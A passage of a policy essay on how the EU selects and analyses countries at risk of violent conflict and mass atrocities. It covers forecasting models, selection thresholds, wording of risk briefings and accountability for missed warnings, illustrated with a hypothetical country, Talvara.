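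Delegations, the staff closest to a country, have lost influence over which countries become priorities. Under the 2017 rules, they contributed to the regional desks' review before managers selected the priorities. The 2023 division of tasks involves them only after the selection, when they help choose the type of analysis. They can presumably still telephone the desk in Brussels. One argument for keeping them at a distance is that a delegation has to work with its host government and may not want the country on the list. But an analyst at headquarters is less likely to know local details, such as that the mayor in Talvara has twice sent the young men home.

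Member states also have a smaller formal role than in 2017, when they discussed the risks in the Political and Security Committee and gave "input and guidance" on them. They now attend a presentation of the result.

The intelligence assessments and the index may point to different countries. According to the 2017 rules, the index measures the risk to people in the country, while the intelligence services concentrate on risks to the EU and its members. A country whose collapse would send refugees to Europe could therefore look more urgent than one where more civilians are in danger. It makes sense to consider the EU's influence, since analysing a country where it can do nothing may waste a place in the selection. Strategic interest is harder to justify as a criterion if the purpose is to protect civilians.

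### The analysis and the two years after it

The type of analysis depends on how close the violence seems to be. A structural country assessment suits a country where conflict might break out within four years, and covers ten subjects, including the rule of law and relations between groups. A conflict analysis screening suits an acute risk or a continuing conflict, and covers the people involved, their motives and possible scenarios. Since 2023, officials have also been able to analyse a region if the danger crosses borders. Talvara would probably need a screening, because a structural assessment could easily miss the militia leaders.

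The delegation leads the analysis, with support from headquarters and sometimes outside experts. Staff from its political and aid sections take part, and member states' embassies are invited. They may work online or with a visiting mission, depending on the budget, the need for secrecy and the delegation's preference. The delegation then drafts an action plan that describes the conflict, its main causes and what the EU should do about them, including how to keep its aid from making matters worse.

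The workshops and interviews required by the rules bring in a lot of local knowledge, but colleagues in a workshop can also settle on the view of their most senior member. The rules don't provide for private first estimates, which the Delphi and IDEA methods use. A delegation could collect those by email in a day.

A steering group of heads of division validates the plan, and member states discuss it in a Council working group. By default the plan is unclassified but has limited distribution, so people in the country will not normally see it. Officials monitor each priority for two years after its selection, so with 15 new priorities a year they could be monitoring 30 at once.

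Two years after the plan, the delegation and the member states' embassies report on progress. This schedule is slow for atrocity prevention. If managers chose Talvara in 2026, the analysis would take place in 2027 and the progress report would arrive in about 2029, near the end of the four years that the index covers. A country that has had an analysis in the past three years does not qualify for a new one, but headquarters can update up to five action plans a year in the meantime.

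The European Commission's 2017 rules were stricter about follow-up than the current ones. Delegations had to report after 12 months and explain why any proposals had not been carried out. The current report compares progress with indicators and suggests adjustments, but the rules no longer mention reasons for inaction.

### Looking six months ahead

Between yearly rankings, EEAS staff do horizon scanning, a qualitative review of political and security developments that could cause instability within about six months. They draw on their own media monitoring and on briefings by conflict experts. Bressan gives the fighting that broke out in Sudan in April 2023 as an example of what horizon scanning can detect, although the fighting was not prevented. She does not count false alarms, so the example is weak evidence of the method's reliability.

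The Joint Research Centre has also developed a faster statistical tool, the Dynamic Conflict Risk Model, which forecasts violent conflict within countries up to six months ahead. A Joint Research Centre (2022) poster presented it as a pilot for Africa with a focus on climate-related causes of conflict. The forecasts are for administrative regions, not the map squares that many academic models use, because diplomats find regions easier to work with. Officials can contact a region's governor, which is harder when a map square covers parts of several provinces.

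No single document establishes whether officials now use the model. In November 2023, Corbane, Galariotis and Valli listed it in *Science4Peace* among four tools on a restricted portal for officials. Two months later, Bressan wrote that the EEAS was still working out how to include the results once they were available. *The Future of Conflict Early Warning*, the Disaster Risk Management Knowledge Centre's announcement of a March 2025 workshop, describes the model as part of the centre's support for the early warning system.

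Officials can therefore consult the model, but the 2023 rules do not name it among the sources for choosing priorities, and none of these documents shows that it has caused a country to be put on the list or kept off it. It would be most useful for the five additions during the year, when desk officers need evidence that danger has grown in a particular region since the yearly ranking.

### Caution and the length of the list

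The developers' preference for false alarms over underestimates, which Bressan reports, could apply to either of the EU's models. She does not specify which one, or how they built the preference in. It would be safest to put it in the threshold for action and leave the probabilities alone. An office that wants to minimise expected harm should flag a country if:

p > F / (F + M)

Here p is the probability of an onset, F is how bad a false alarm is, and M is how bad a missed onset is. If a missed onset is 24 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/25, or 4 percent, which happens to be the threshold the Early Warning Project uses. An office that considers a missed onset even worse than that can lower the threshold without changing anyone's estimate of p.

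Raising the probabilities themselves causes trouble because other people may do the same. Suppose Talvara's risk is 5 percent, the modellers double the odds to be safe, and an analyst who does not know this doubles them again. The directors would then see 17 percent. If they suspect exaggeration, they will reduce the figure, but they cannot know by how much.

In practice the directors' capacity sets the threshold. They have ten places, so the threshold is the risk in the tenth country. In the Early Warning Project's 2024–25 ranking, Bangladesh was 13th with 4.9 percent. An office with room for only 12 countries would have left it out, and so would have acted as if a missed onset were at most about 19 times as bad as a false alarm, though it might never have discussed that judgement. The directors could at least ask to see the next five countries and what including them would require.

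A longer list isn't necessarily better, because directors given 30 countries might spend a few minutes on each and return to the ones they already worry about. The EU's arrangement is sensible because false alarms on the long first list take little work to handle, and the intensive work is reserved for the few countries on the short second list. But the second list will also miss onsets that the first one caught, and the office can measure these misses only if it keeps both lists.

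### What officials use and trust

*The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which the developers of these tools asked policymakers who took part in the March 2025 workshop in Brussels how they work. Most respondents used quantitative data regularly, but few had adopted AI tools. They were short of time, training and access to suitable tools, and had doubts about the quality of the data. They wanted more automation, and data that fitted into the reports and briefings they already had to write.

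The proceedings do not state how many people answered. Officials who attend a workshop on data are probably keener on data than their colleagues, so regular use may be less common across the EU's institutions. The finding about AI may also be out of date, because the tools have since improved and spread a great deal.

Institutions are partly responsible for limited access. According to the Civil Protection Knowledge Network's *Launch of the revamped Science4Peace portal*, officials get only basic access by default, and selected staff can see further analysis. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a leaked forecast could offend a government or endanger a source, but a desk officer may then have to judge a score without seeing all the information behind it.

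Panellists at the workshop said that many desk officers find data hard to interpret and that some decision-makers put more trust in intelligence gathered by people. Officials also want to know who is involved in a conflict, where it is and how many people it affects, and a probability does not include this information. Remedies proposed at the workshop included chatbots that answer questions in plain words and "data translators", people who explain a model's output to policymakers. A chatbot could help an official find Talvara's score in seconds, and a good translator would also warn her that the score predates the postponed election.

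Bressan complains that the EU scores its models but not its experts, and the selection process makes this complaint more serious. The index only helps produce the first list. People then decide which half of it to keep, informed by intelligence reports that outsiders cannot assess. Bressan wants the European Parliament to ensure that someone compares how well the different sources predict.

The written consultation would be a good place to start collecting forecasts. Each department could estimate the probability of violent conflict in each of the 20 countries before the directors meet. The index counts violence as a conflict once it causes 25 deaths a year, so the EEAS would have enough results to compare departments within a few years. If a department forecast conflict badly, there would be little reason to trust its forecasts of mass killing, which is harder to predict.

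Scores will not help if junior analysts can't make themselves heard. The Egmont Institute's *Reinvigorating Early Warning for Conflict Prevention in the Post-Lisbon European Union* (2013) recommended that the EEAS not copy the Commission's hierarchical culture, on the grounds that it would discourage warnings. Bressan cites research that found successful warnings in the EEAS depended on analysts being able to bypass the hierarchy at the right moment. An analyst who hears that a militia is buying trucks should not have to wait for the next yearly consultation to report it.

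### When no action follows

The EU's process is stronger on analysis than on action. Delegations must report what they did, but according to Bressan they usually receive no extra money and no binding instruction to follow the recommendations. Most spending that the EU and its members label as prevention goes to managing crises that have already begun. Spending on Georgia rose only after the 2008 war, despite specific outside warnings beforehand. There was no serious preventive effort in Mali before the 2012 crisis or in Burkina Faso before 2015.

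These cases are better evidence about European habits than about the current system, which began operating worldwide only in September 2014. A test of the system's later record would compare spending with the yearly priorities, but the EU does not publish those priorities, so researchers cannot tell whether the system missed a country that received no help or managers chose that country and then neglected it.

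Competition for money has since increased. Desmidt and Gianesello (2026) consulted officials in EU institutions and member states for *Strategic choices to connect peace defence and deterrence* and found that attention and funds were moving towards defence, especially on the EU's eastern border. Officials increasingly describe deterrence as conflict prevention, and deterring Russia may well prevent a war, but it will not restrain a militia in Talvara.

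Schvitz and colleagues cite a study, conducted with the International Monetary Fund, which found that one dollar spent on prevention can save up to 103 dollars later. The savings may not appear in the budget that paid for the prevention.

Bressan recommends borrowing from humanitarian agencies, which agree in advance what they will do when a flood or storm forecast reaches a certain level, and set the money aside. The cost of such a plan depends heavily on how often the alarm is false:

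cost per onset prevented = c / (p × e)

In this formula, c is the cost of responding once, p is the risk when the alarm sounds and e is the share of onsets that the response prevents. If a mediator costs €200,000, the risk is 6 percent and mediation prevents half of onsets, each prevented mass killing costs about €6.7 million. That would be a bargain, but nobody knows the value of e. A much stronger warning would be needed to justify a response costing €200 million, such as a large peacekeeping force.

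Unlike a flood, a government can also manipulate the trigger for automatic funding. If it learned that 100 recorded deaths would release money to its opponents, it could hide some of the deaths. Automatic funding therefore suits small measures that would be useful even after a false alarm, such as paying local monitors or keeping a mediator ready to travel. Larger decisions will still need people to weigh the evidence.

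### Other arrangements

Germany's foreign ministry has its own crisis forecasting unit, PREVIEW, and in September 2025 it organised a conference in Berlin with the Center for Crisis Early Warning at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. The centre's report, *Symposium On Crisis Early Warning* (2025), records that more than 120 officials and researchers took part. They agreed that forecasts are useful only if decision-makers understand and trust them, and many found forecasts that drew on regional knowledge more relevant. Both points are participants' opinions rather than test results. The report does not set out who in the ministry chooses countries or who may overrule a forecast, so Germany is difficult to compare with the EU on those points.

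A single ministry has one advantage over the EEAS, because one minister controls its desk officers, ambassadors and budget. The EEAS has to reach agreement with the Commission, and member states can still pursue their own policies. But Bressan found that some member states had struggled to build forecasting systems because diplomats and technical staff communicated badly. The EU avoided much of this by having its scientists and diplomats develop the models together over several years.

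The Early Warning Project publishes its ranking, so journalists and threatened communities can use it, but no government has to respond. The EU keeps its list private and follows it with a formal process. Even officials can be unaware of a private list, as happened with the US Atrocities Watchlist.

African organisations take part in the EU's process mainly as partners. According to its *Conflict Prevention, Peace building and Mediation*, the EEAS sometimes analyses a country jointly with the African Union or the United Nations. A joint analysis brings in people with better access and makes it harder for the host government to dismiss the result as European interference. But a host government with influence in the partner organisation may be able to soften the findings.

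### Putting the risk into words

A warning may reach a minister as one paragraph in a morning's reading. Its writer has to convey a small probability of mass atrocities without making it sound negligible or certain.

Words alone are a poor way to convey a probability. Bressan reproduces a scale from US intelligence that runs from "remote" and "almost no chance" through "roughly even odds" to "nearly certain". Talvara's 6 percent would fall near the bottom, and a minister who reads that mass killing is a remote possibility will probably disregard the warning. "Serious risk" is too vague, because one reader may take it to mean 5 percent and another 50. Bressan cites research suggesting that people make more precise foreign policy judgements when they use numerical probabilities, even with little training.

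An analyst should give a comparison with any risk estimate. She could write, "We estimate a 6 percent chance of a new mass killing in Talvara within two years, nearly four times the average for all countries. A mass killing is still unlikely." She should then name the likely perpetrators, the community at risk and the district, and say what would raise or lower the estimate. This fits on half a page, leaving room for the decision the minister has to make.

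The number of potential victims may affect a decision less than the analyst expects. The psychologist Paul Slovic, a contributor to the collection by Zapata and colleagues, describes three obstacles to action. Psychic numbing means that people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of lives in danger. If concern grew with the square root of that number, for example, a threat to 10,000 people would cause only ten times as much concern as a threat to 100. Pseudoinefficacy is the feeling that helping some people is hardly worthwhile because many others cannot be helped. The prominence effect is a tendency to choose the option that is easiest to defend, such as protecting national security, even among people who say they value saving lives just as much.

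Much of the research behind these ideas is about ordinary people deciding whether to help strangers, and a minister with advisers and a budget may behave differently. But *Walk the talk*, a study of the EU, includes both psychic numbing and the weight of national interests among the constraints on preventive action.

Each obstacle suggests a different change to the briefing. A short account of one threatened family can make the danger easier to grasp, as long as the briefing gives the probability alongside it and omits details that would identify the family. An analyst can counter pseudoinefficacy by explaining what a mediator could achieve in one district, without presenting the whole country's problems as the task. She can address the prominence effect by asking the committee to discuss the conflict between aims openly. If the government wants to keep Talvara's army as an ally, the committee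 should have to state how much risk to civilians it will accept in return.

### Whether persuasion endangers accuracy

Chiara De Franco, writing in the same collection, sees warning as a deliberate attempt to persuade, and thinks institutions misunderstand it when they treat it as a transfer of information. Warning may have to overcome long-held beliefs about a country or about the national interest. Warners should know whether they want to change how likely the recipient thinks the event is, why he thinks it matters to him, or how willing he is to act. They should then shape the message for that person and purpose, and judge it by whether it achieved the purpose.

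This is good advice for someone whose reports go unread, but it rewards exaggeration. If success means that the minister acted, an analyst will do better by writing 20 percent when the risk is 6 percent. The minister may not notice for years. But after 20 of these warnings, he would expect about four mass killings and would probably have seen one, so he would have good reason to ignore the next warning. Tetlock observed that experts overstate the likelihood of events they want others to worry about, which suggests that this temptation is common.

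Choosing what to emphasise is less harmful, but the argument that persuades someone to act can also determine what they do. An analyst might tell an interior minister that violence in Talvara would drive refugees across the border. Even if this is accurate and gets his attention, he might respond by closing the border, which would trap the people she was trying to protect.

An office can let writers make a briefing persuasive without letting them alter the estimate. Before anyone discussed the audience, the analysts would agree on the probability, the main evidence and the strongest reasons for doubt. Every version of the briefing would include the same short statement of these points. The writer could choose the opening, the examples and the recommendations, but would have to go back to the analysts to change the probability. The office should also score the estimate separately from the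 briefing, because a briefing's persuasiveness does not show whether the estimate was accurate.

### Who answers for a wrong warning

Suppose directors leave Talvara off the list and a mass killing begins there a year later. Each group involved may have a truthful defence. The modellers can point out that the index showed an elevated risk, and the regional desk can produce the email in which it recommended Talvara. The directors can reply that they had ten places and other countries looked worse, and the delegation can say that nobody asked it for an analysis.

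The 2023 rules assign tasks in detail but make no one answerable for a missed or false warning. Participants in the Berlin symposium agreed that technology cannot replace human accountability, and those at the Brussels workshop listed accountability among the risks of relying on data and AI. Neither group's published conclusions specify who should explain a failure.

The fairest principle is that people should answer for what they had the power to change. The directors and the senior officials who approve the list chose where to put the EU's effort, so they should have to explain that choice. They should not be able to blame the model, which only supplied evidence, or an analyst whose advice they were free to reject. The modellers are responsible for errors in the data and for disclosing known weaknesses. Analysts have to show that they passed on what they knew, including their doubts. If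 managers gave an analyst two hours to check 20 countries, the managers are largely responsible for the resulting mistakes.

Explaining a decision is different from taking the blame for its outcome. A single bad outcome is weak evidence that anyone did their job badly. A reviewer should ask what each person knew at the time and whether they followed it up. Ignoring a credible report about lists of intended victims would be a fault even if the killing never happened. People will soon send an office fewer warnings if it punishes every false alarm, and too many if it punishes only missed onsets.

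The review also has to cover more than the famous cases. Participants in the Brussels workshop wanted researchers to document successes, which would help justify spending on prevention, but they also warned against cherry-picking. A reviewer could take all 20 countries from one year's first list, including those the directors dropped, and compare the forecasts, the reasons for selection, the action taken and the outcome. She would need access to confidential files. The EU could publish the list after five years, when it would embarrass fewer governments, and outsiders could then begin to check the record.
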